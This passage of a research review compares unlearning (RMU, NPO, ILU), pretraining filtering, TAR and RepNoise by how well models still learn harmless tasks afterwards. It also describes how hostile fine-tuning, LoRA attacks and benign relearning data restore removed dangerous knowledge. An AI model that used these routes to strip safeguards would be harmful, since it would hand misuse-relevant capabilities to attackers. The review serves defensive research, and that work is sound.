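The same data had the opposite effect on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Its score fell from 80.78% to between 72.90% and 74.51%, depending on the training method. Chen and colleagues argue that heavy reinforcement learning makes a model's output very sensitive to small changes in its weights. They say the reinforcement learning that makes ordinary instruction-tuned models helpful and safe is much lighter and changes the weights less. If so, training for reasoning would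 interfere with later fine-tuning more than safety training does.

QwQ-32B started about 12 points higher and so had less to gain, but that doesn't explain why it finished 10 points lower. The training data could explain it, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in the circuit examples, and copying it may have displaced habits that worked better for QwQ-32B. Evidence from other models is mixed on whether fine-tuning harms reasoning models more. In the Shadow-FT experiments, the Qwen 3 models, which have a built-in reasoning mode, had the largest losses among the seven models in the table. Yet one of the largest losses in the GIFT experiments was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Chen's team also didn't vary the amount of safety training, so their claim that it does little harm is an untested inference from how light that training was.

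### Safety data is only part of post-training

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training, because a finished model differs from its base version by all of post-training, and any part of post-training could change how well the model fine-tunes. Shadow-FT and GIFT therefore cannot attribute any of the loss to safety training. Partial adaptation has the same limitation because it scales all of post-training up or down together.

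Alssum and colleagues came closer to answering this question by starting from a base model and adding only their own safety data. After further training on school mathematics problems, their Llama-2-7B solved 24.8% of the test questions. But they didn't fine-tune a copy without the safety data, so we can't tell whether the safety data lowered the score.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, did train such copies, although they were mainly studying how long safeguards last. They taught Llama-2 base models to follow instructions using 52,000 chat examples, mixed with between zero and about 7,700 safety examples. The safety examples paired harmful prompts with responses from Meta's safety-trained Llama-2 chat model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the full set of safety examples cut the share of harmful answers from 63% to 3%.

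The team then fine-tuned every version on two harmless datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, and GPT-3.5 scored the fine-tuned models' conversation from 1 to 10. SAMSum contains chat messages to summarize, and the score is the percentage word overlap with human summaries. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning. For the two smaller amounts of safety data, it shows the versions trained on randomly chosen examples.

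| Model and task | No safety data | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | About 7,700 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 5.75 | 6.31 | 6.04 | 5.96 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 40.21 | 50.30 | 51.16 | 51.02 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5.75 | 6.33 | 6.34 | 6.36 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 50.74 | 58.51 | 52.79 | 52.26 |

The versions with safety data did better in every row. The team also tried safety examples that were especially similar or dissimilar to the later task. Including those tests, the versions with safety data did better in 26 of 28 comparisons and worse by less than a tenth of a point in the other two.

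These results don't show that safety training helps models learn. A 10-point improvement in summarizing from 1,000 safety examples is hard to believe, and an unlucky training run for the version without them would better explain the difference. The tables give no margins of error. The versions with safety data also trained on more examples in total, because the control had no other data in place of the safety examples.

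The experiment is evidence against the idea that this kind of safety data makes models much harder to adapt in general. The evidence is limited because the safety training was purely supervised and probably much lighter than a large company's. Neither task was close to the subjects the models had learned to refuse, so a closer one, such as vaccine research, might give a different result.

Hsiung and colleagues also recorded conversation scores before fine-tuning. For the models trained without safety data, fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the score from 6.93 to 5.75 at 7 billion parameters and from 7.48 to 5.75 at 13 billion. Direct tuning can evidently make an instruction-tuned model worse even if its developer gave it no safety examples.

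### The alignment tax is a different loss

Researchers have studied another drawback of safety training much more closely, the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". This is a drop in ability that appears as soon as the training ends, before any further fine-tuning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on this tax to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

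*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax for reasoning models as a fall in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. Write $J$ for a model's score, $\theta_0$ for its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ for its parameters afterwards. If $T$ stands for fine-tuning on some harmless task, the two losses are

$$\text{safety tax} = J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)$$

$$\text{loss in fine-tuning accuracy} = J(T(\theta_0)) - J(T(\theta))$$

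A model can perform worse before fine-tuning without becoming harder to adapt, and vice versa. Hsiung's 7-billion-parameter model with the full safety set started with a lower conversation score than the one without safety data (6.68 against 6.93), but scored higher after training on Alpaca (5.96 against 5.75). The Llama-2 model that Rosati and colleagues defended kept its performance on ordinary text but lost the ability to learn a harmless task.

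The kind of safety data affects how much accuracy a model loses. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes reasoning models that lost accuracy on three benchmarks after safety training. A dataset of direct refusals made the models safer than SafeChain did, a set of safety examples with written-out reasoning, but also reduced their accuracy more. Direct refusals might also do more harm to later fine-tuning, since they teach a short, fixed response, but the experiment did not test this.

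### How to isolate the effect of safety training

To separate safety training from the rest, a developer could post-train one base model twice, once with the usual safety data and once with neutral data as a matched control. The developer would then fine-tune both versions, along with the original base model, on the same new task. If $F$ is the score after fine-tuning, the total effect of post-training splits into two parts:

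$$F_{\text{base}} - F_{\text{safe}} = \left(F_{\text{base}} - F_{\text{neutral}}\right) + \left(F_{\text{neutral}} - F_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of post-training without safety data, and the second is the effect of using safety data instead of neutral data. Either effect could be negative, because post-training may also help a model learn.

Two more versions would test the argument about reinforcement learning. The developer would make the safe and neutral models with light reinforcement learning, then make both again with heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning. If Chen and colleagues are right, the heavy versions should fine-tune worse whether or not their training included safety data. Comparing all four versions would also show whether the two kinds of training do more damage together than separately.

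The new tasks should include some far from dangerous subjects, such as summarizing meetings, and some close to them, such as answering toxicology questions. On the second kind, the developer should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that can answer correctly but refuses needs a different remedy from one that has failed to learn the material.

Olmo 3 would suit this experiment because its training data is public, so outside researchers could replace the safety examples and repeat the post-training. They would need several runs of each version. When Chen's team repeated the same fine-tuning, without the drift penalty, from three random starting points, the scores ranged from 81.03% to 81.88%. With only one run per version, chance could hide a one-point drop caused by safety training, or make one appear when safety training had no effect.

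## What do unlearning and data filtering do to later learning?

In the few tests so far, unlearning lowered models' later fine-tuning accuracy on unrelated tasks by between zero and about two points. Losses can be larger on subjects close to the removed material. When researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, models were worse at learning to detect toxicity, by almost nine points on the hardest test. No one has published the same comparison for dangerous biology.

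### How RMU and NPO work

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The developer needs a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of ordinary text. Training then minimizes

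$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| M(x_f) - v \right\|^2 + \alpha \left\| M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \right\|^2$$

$M(x)$ denotes the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces when it reads a text $x$, and $M_0(x)$ denotes those of a frozen copy of the original model. The first term pulls the activations for a forget text $x_f$ towards a target $v$, which disrupts the information the model would need to answer questions about that text. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for a retain text $x_r$ close to those of the frozen copy.

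*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes $v$ as a random vector. In one version of the WMDP paper, the method is called CUT and instead shifts the original activations in the direction that separates the prompt "You are a novice" at a subject from "You are an expert". CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

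The average doesn't show the losses in subjects close to the unlearned material. Scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, while college biology scores changed little. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that this is likely because a model stores different knowledge in overlapping representations, and RMU disturbs them without distinguishing between features.

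Negative preference optimization, or NPO, works on the model's answers instead. The crudest way to remove an answer is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the answer less likely. It has no stopping point, so it can wreck the whole model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents NPO as a simple fix. It adapts preference training to use only the worse answer from each pair. The loss given in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) simplifies to the average, over the forget set, of

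$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{P_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer $y$ to a question $x$, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The ratio starts at 1, and training pushes it towards 0. The push weakens as $r$ falls, at a rate that depends on the constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was, the push has about 2% of its initial strength, whereas with gradient ascent it would still be at full strength.

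Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material. Much of that knowledge may remain in the weights afterward, and if it does, a little fine-tuning can bring it back. A model trained on filtered data never learned the material, so it has to learn it from new data.

### Fine-tuning accuracy after unlearning

Wang's team tested how both methods hold up when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. They also proposed an addition to each, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which minimizes

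$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \ell(w \circ \theta;\, D) \right\|^2$$

The first term, $\ell_u$, is the ordinary RMU or NPO loss, including its retain term. In the second, $D$ is a harmless dataset, $\ell$ is the model's error on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier $w$ scales the model's output and stays fixed at 1. The gradient of the error with respect to $w$ measures how much the error on $D$ would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. ILU drives this gradient towards zero during unlearning, so that later training on harmless data is less likely to move the model back towards its old state. The penalty need not make harmless tasks harder to learn, because it constrains only one number and fine-tuning can still adjust the model in many other ways.

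For unlearning, the team used WMDP's biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles from WikiText as the retain set. The harmless dataset $D$ was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team then fine-tuned each version of Zephyr-7B on six tasks: GSM8K, sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and spotting duplicate questions.

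Forget quality is one minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so random guessing scores about 0.75. The middle column averages this score over three points in fine-tuning: a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end.

| Model | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Forget quality during fine-tuning | Average fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.37 | 82.50 |
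| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 82.43 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 82.32 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 80.30 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 81.18 |

Unlearning with RMU left average fine-tuning accuracy almost unchanged. NPO lowered the average by 2.2 points, with a 4-point drop on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. There was no matched control, so some of that loss might come from NPO's 2,000 extra training steps rather than from forgetting.

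The RMU model's fine-tuning accuracy rose with each epoch, or pass through the new data, while its forgetting faded. Its forget quality averaged 0.42 during fine-tuning, barely above the 0.37 of a model that had never unlearned anything. The RMU model adapted as well as the original but lost most of its protection. With ILU, it adapted about equally well and kept nearly all of that protection. ILU was less effective when the new data came from the forget set. After one pass through 60 such examples, forget quality fell from 0.68 to 0.54 with ILU and to 0.36 without it.

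The team repeated the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and NPO did not appear to make this model harder to adapt. The original model scored 0.75 on GSM8K, where every other version scored above 55, which is probably a failed run or a misprint. On the other five tasks, the averages differ only slightly, at 89.9 for the original, 91.4 for NPO and 91.8 for NPO with ILU. With GSM8K included, they are 75.02, 85.54 and 85.81, and most of that larger gap is due to the original's GSM8K score.

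The experiments have two limitations. Wang and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off, so the averages give little information about whether an unlearned model needs more data or steps to reach that point. Also, none of the six tasks involves biology.

### The dilemma of recoverable knowledge

Fine-tuning data can restore removed material without containing it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that harmless sentences similar in structure to the removed ones brought back apparently forgotten content more reliably than sentences about the same subject. A company that screens its customers' data for dangerous topics could therefore let through a dataset that undoes the unlearning, and the customer might never notice.

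Making the removal permanent could harm legitimate users who work in related fields. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes an unlearned model on vaccine research, partly to recover virology knowledge that the unlearning probably damaged. If a few hundred training steps restore that knowledge, they may also restore some of the dangerous knowledge, because both depend on the same facts about how viruses infect cells. If the safeguard prevents the recovery, the model may learn vaccine research poorly no matter how much data the laboratory supplies.

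Li, Pan and colleagues ran into a form of this problem while developing their method. They had collected harmless biology texts for the retain set, to protect the model's general knowledge of biology. They got better results with WikiText, because text too close to the forget set risked teaching the unwanted knowledge again. Using WikiText made forgetting more thorough, but the method then could not separate introductory virology from the knowledge it was meant to remove. TAR, the tamper-resistance method, builds on an unlearning step, so it may have the same problem.

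The dilemma is more serious the more the two kinds of knowledge overlap. A safeguard might leave most of virology intact if it targets a few laboratory protocols, but not if it targets virology in general. The ILU results don't show how serious the dilemma is, because learning to sort news articles doesn't use the removed knowledge. A proper test would fine-tune RMU, NPO and ILU models on vaccine research, then measure both what they learned and what dangerous knowledge returned.

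### Filtering out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest public test of filtering as a safeguard, and it has a control that most studies of unlearning lack. The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, with the same design and the same total of 550 billion tokens. A language model extracted key terms from the WMDP biology papers, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. Removing every flagged document discarded 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage on selected text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in that final stage and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

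The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks and on school and college biology. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of the harmless biology test because those subjects overlap too much with the WMDP questions. Any loss of harmless knowledge close to the filtered topics would be most likely to appear in those two subjects.

*Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned models on WikiText, a harmless dataset, to test whether the dangerous knowledge would return. It did not return in the filtered models, but circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, soon stopped working under the same fine-tuning. The main experiments did not measure how well the models learned from WikiText or any other harmless dataset. They therefore show that filtering survives harmless fine-tuning, but not whether it makes that fine-tuning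 less successful.

The hostile fine-tuning gives indirect evidence about how filtering affects legitimate learning. The attack data consisted of published biology papers, and the filtered models still resisted gaining the knowledge after training on 305 million tokens of them. Some of the questions used to measure that knowledge concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that research on these has significant benefits for gene therapy. *Deep Ignorance* treats a low score on such questions as a success, but a gene-therapy laboratory would see a model that had learned too little from the relevant literature. Because the paper scored the result only as resistance to attack, it doesn't show how much worse the model would be at a real gene-therapy task.

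A laboratory could get around some of these limits by putting papers in the prompt instead of training on them, and so could an attacker. On 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from doing well even with the abstract. A filtered model can therefore still work with material close to the filtered topics, although a prompt can't supply all the background that a specialist task may need.

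### Toxicity filters and toxicity detectors

The clearest measurements of near-domain loss come from content moderation. Developers often filter abusive text out of pretraining data so that models produce less of it, but a website may later want to fine-tune one of those models to detect abuse.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a large collection of web text. An automatic classifier gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and each filter removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned every model on the same datasets for recognizing toxic language. The model pretrained on unfiltered C4 was the undefended control. One of the fine-tuning datasets, DynaHate, has several rounds of deliberately difficult examples, and the table includes the third and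 fourth.

| Pretraining text | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |

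The strictest filter lowered the fine-tuned score by less than a point on ToxiGen but by 8.6 points on the last round of DynaHate, so testing only on easy examples would have revealed little of the loss. The size of the effect also depends on the original text. On the Pile, which has more books and academic writing, an equally strict filter lowered the score on the same round by only 2.8 points.

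Filtered models also train on less text, which could make them worse at everything, but the kind of text removed evidently matters too. Longpre's team found that the strictest C4 filter lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7% on average, compared with 5.2% for toxicity detection. Toxicity detection improved, however, when a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4. It also improved when the least toxic 8% was removed.

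Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding toxic data instead of removing it. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an unmoderated online forum, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The models trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognizing toxic statements, though the team did not fine-tune them as detectors in these experiments. The team did fine-tune them to produce less toxic text, which is another harmless purpose for which someone might adapt a model.

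After preference training, the model pretrained without 4chan data scored 38.86 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, where lower is better. The model pretrained with 10% 4chan data scored 27.45, even though it had been more toxic before preference training. On a second set of prompts, the scores were 29.67 and 13.02. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller, about two points on each set. The models with more 4chan data had also trained on more text in total, but the benefit shrank again at 20%, so extra text alone probably doesn't explain it.

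Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which rarely meets a concept does not represent it separately from others. They define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 giving the direction in which the model's activations represent the concept. A value of 0 means that no other concept shares that direction, and 1 means that another shares it completely. The team trained tiny models that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. Patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding more examples brought them down towards the average. If large models behave similarly, fine-tuning that targets a filtered concept would also disturb its neighbours, which would make the task harder to learn cleanly.

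It is unclear how far these results apply to biology. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work differently for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, than for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Toxicity detection also requires the concept that the filter removed, whereas much of vaccine research is only related to what a biology filter targets. The average loss in biology could therefore be smaller, though tasks that depend on the missing facts might suffer more.

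### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. But researchers also study these viruses to track outbreaks and develop vaccines, so the exclusion could hurt their work.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *ViroBench*. They class Evo 2 among the models trained on no viruses other than phages, which infect bacteria. For each model, they trained a small classifier on its internal representations without changing the model. The classifiers had to predict a virus's taxonomic group and the kind of host it infects. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, either for viruses from groups absent from the classifier's training data or for viruses discovered later.

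| Model | Viruses seen in pretraining | Family tree, new groups | Family tree, later viruses | Host, new groups | Host, later viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.88 | 64.91 | 84.56 | 54.84 |
| Evo 2 (40B) | Phages only | 58.48 | 51.33 | 81.27 | 45.71 |
| AIDO.DNA (7B) | None | 69.87 | 55.27 | 80.65 | 47.47 |

Evo 2 trails LucaVirus in every column, by as much as 17 points. The viruses missing from Evo 2's training data may not be the cause, since AIDO.DNA was trained on no viruses at all and still beat Evo 2 in three of the four columns. Evo 2 also did better than LucaVirus at predicting the hosts of RNA viruses, by 79.76 to 74.28 on new groups. The models differ in size, design and the rest of their training data, and any of these could account for the gaps.

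Ye's team also retrained a small genome model on a mixture of human, multi-species and viral sequences, which raised its average score from 23.48 to 39.32. This shows that the choice of training data can matter a lot, but the team changed more than the share of viral sequences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of including them.

Fully fine-tuning Evo 2 might give a different result from training a classifier on top of it. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the model's predictions for the excluded kinds of virus improve quickly with further training. If so, the exclusion may not hinder legitimate researchers much, but it would also do little to protect against anyone else with the weights.

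No one has published a comparison of Evo 2 with a matched control, meaning a second Evo 2 pretrained with the viruses included. Building that control at full scale would produce the model the developers were trying to avoid, so it would be safer to start with a pair of smaller models and less sensitive viruses.

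## How much harmless learning survives tamper-resistance training?

Most harmless learning seems to survive when the new task is far from the subject that a defence blocks. A Llama-2 model protected by a method called RepNoise learned five harmless writing tasks as well as an unprotected copy did. Models protected by TAR still improved at economics, but that test had no unprotected model for comparison. The effect of newer methods on fine-tuning accuracy has ranged from a gain of nine points to a drop of 19. None of these tests used a task close to the blocked subject, where TAR's design would probably prevent much of the harmless learning.

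### How TAR rehearses an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct against simulated attacks on its own weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with an initial safeguard that pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. A little fine-tuning would undo this, so a second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It repeats four steps 750 times:

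1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how confidently the copy now predicts dangerous text that it has not seen.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it less confident, and apply that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, adjust the original model to preserve its behaviour on harmless text.

The whole procedure minimizes

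$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the model's parameters $\theta$ after a simulated attack. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over several kinds of attack, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each part counts. For dangerous knowledge, the tamper-resistance loss is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

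$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = \sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ as the next one, and the loss is averaged over the dangerous text. The loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, which amounts to random guessing. When the team tried maximizing the attacker's error directly, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the error then quickly fell. With the entropy loss, the error stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

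The retain loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \left\| h_{\theta}(x) - h_{0}(x) \right\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting harmless text $x$. The second keeps the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ close to $h_0(x)$, their values before this stage of training. Both terms evaluate the model before anyone fine-tunes it. TAR therefore rewards the model for keeping its present abilities, but not for staying easy to train on harmless data.

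### The price in general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version with 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, excluding biosecurity-related subjects, and on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | WMDP biology, before attacks | WMDP biology, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
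| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Attack rehearsal only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The full method lowered the general knowledge score by 12.6 points. A milder setting, with $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1, lowered it by only 4.8 points, but attackers then recovered somewhat more of the dangerous knowledge. The initial safeguard alone lowered the score by 7.6 points, so rehearsing attacks does not account for all of the full method's loss.

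The team tested trainability only for the strongest settings. These losses of stability don't measure it, so we can't tell whether the milder version adapts better.

### The economics test

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether protected models could still learn by fine-tuning two of them on economics texts, with two passes through the data. On MMLU's high-school economics questions, the biosecurity model's score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 and the chemistry model's from 58.6 to 62.8. Scores for dangerous knowledge hardly changed, going from 28.1 to 30.1 for the biosecurity model and from 28.4 to 27.5 for the chemistry model.

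This shows that TAR doesn't stop all harmless learning, but it doesn't show how much TAR prevents, because the team didn't report the undefended model's results before or after the same training. The economics questions are part of the general MMLU set, on which the biosecurity version had lost 12.6 points. If the undefended model scored 70 on them before training, for example, the protected model would have finished below that, and its gain would be a partial recovery of lost ability. Ordinary training can evidently repair some of this damage. When the team built another version of TAR to protect refusals, they added 100 steps of general instruction training to improve the model's abilities.

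Another problem is that the economics training used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas the attacks simulated during TAR training used rates 10 to 20 times higher. At the lower rate, the biosecurity defence largely failed. Hostile fine-tuning brought accuracy on the dangerous questions back to about 60%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Because the biosecurity model could learn both harmful and harmless material at this rate, its economics result is weak evidence on whether TAR blocks one and allows the other. The chemistry result is better evidence, because hostile fine-tuning at the same rate raised accuracy on the dangerous questions to no more than 30%.

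TAR's training simulated only attacks that change all the parameters, and LoRA attacks restored most of the biosecurity model's dangerous knowledge. TAR might therefore not hinder a hospital that fine-tunes with LoRA, but it wouldn't hinder an attacker who does the same.

### Harmless data that overlaps with the blocked subject

Economics is far from biosecurity, but Tamirisa and colleagues warn of problems when the training data is closer to it. When an attack on a TAR model fails to recover the dangerous knowledge, the model's general accuracy also ends up low. This helps the defender if the user is an attacker, but the team points out that legitimate users must also keep blocked material out of their training data, or their fine-tuned model may perform poorly. On this account, including such material could also spoil what the model would otherwise have learned from the rest of the data.

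The blocked material was broad. For biosecurity, the rehearsed attacks used text that a language model had labelled as cellular biology, along with a general collection of biology problems. Much of what a vaccine laboratory reads would resemble this material. In one test, the team trained a protected model on biology texts of the blocked kind for 1,000 steps, and its error never fell below 7, which means giving the correct next token a probability of less than 0.1%. A laboratory would at least notice such a failure, since its training error would barely change.

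The 26 attacks also included 500 steps of training on harmless biology text. The team checked only whether dangerous knowledge returned, and it did not. They didn't report whether the model learned any of the harmless biology. A near-domain test could start by repeating this run and adding questions about that text.

### An outside check of the released model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SafeTuneBed, found a larger loss of ability in a TAR model that its developers had released. The model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap was due to format, because in 22% of its responses the TAR model failed to give the letter of an answer, often writing out one of the options instead. With a grader that allowed for this, the score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that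 other defended versions of the same model achieved.

This makes gains after fine-tuning still harder to interpret. A model that often ignores the requested format can improve quickly by learning to answer with a letter, without learning anything about the subject. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless data, but they were testing whether the safeguards survived. TamperBench doesn't score how well a protected model learns the new task, so the check shows damaged ability but not whether TAR also damages fine-tunability.

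### RepNoise turns harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed their defence to meet the four immunization conditions, including trainability. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

$\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the model's error on harmless text, so keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is its error on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training pushes this error up, as in gradient ascent. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the other two terms relative to the first. The noise term is

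$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \text{KL}\left(p(Z \mid X)\, \|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

$Z$ denotes the model's activations when it reads harmful text $X$, and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text for an attacker to use. In practice, the team instead used a distance measure that is easier to estimate, and applied it layer by layer.

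RepNoise includes a noise term because gradient ascent mainly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still represent the harmful text, so an attacker can quickly make the model produce it again. Freezing roughly the first ten layers during RepNoise training eliminated the protection.

RepNoise reduced general ability much less than TAR did, with MMLU accuracy falling only from 46% to 45%. The RepNoise team also fine-tuned the protected and unprotected models on five tasks from GEM, a text-generation benchmark. In these tasks, the model converts between structured records and sentences. Scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer's, with 1 as a perfect match.

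| Task | Unprotected, before | Unprotected, after | RepNoise, before | RepNoise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Conversational Weather | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The two models scored the same on four tasks and differed by 0.01 on the fifth. In the earlier demonstration, the cruder defence had stopped a model from learning a video-game task of the same kind as ViGGO. This test is also stronger than TAR's economics test because it has an undefended control, the protected model had lost hardly any ability that fine-tuning could restore, and the learning rate was as high as in the strongest attacks that RepNoise withstood. At that rate, the model learned the harmless tasks while largely resisting the harmful one.

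However, Rosati and colleagues report that attackers can defeat RepNoise with higher learning rates, more data or a different set of harmful questions. Harmless training can also weaken it. After the model had learned CACAPO, a mild attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the same attack came first. In Tamirisa's tests, a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning attacks, and a model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5%. The two models came from different generations of Llama, but RepNoise had no visible advantage, and it is much easier to keep a model trainable with a defence that doesn't stop attackers from training it.

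### Learning a format and learning a field

In the GEM tasks, the prompt contains most of the content needed for the answer. In ViGGO, for instance, the input gives the facts about a game, and the model has to learn to express them in the required form. Rosati and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the untrained model scored badly and training helped a lot. The low starting scores probably reflect an unfamiliar format more than missing knowledge, and word overlap mainly measures whether the wording is right.

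In many real uses of fine-tuning, the prompt already contains the facts the model needs. Emory's radiology model, for example, learned to turn reports into labels, and the findings were already in the reports. RepNoise's results are therefore encouraging for a hospital with a similar task. They are much weaker evidence for someone who wants to teach a model virology or tax law, because the model must then answer from facts that are not in the prompt. Doll's German medical models suggested that wording can improve before knowledge does, so a test of format could fail to show that a defence had slowed the learning of facts.

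A better test would be to train both models on recent text from one field, then ask them questions that neither could answer beforehand. It would include scores from several points in training, because two models can reach the same final score even if one took far longer to reach it. The GEM comparison reports scores only after one full pass through the data.

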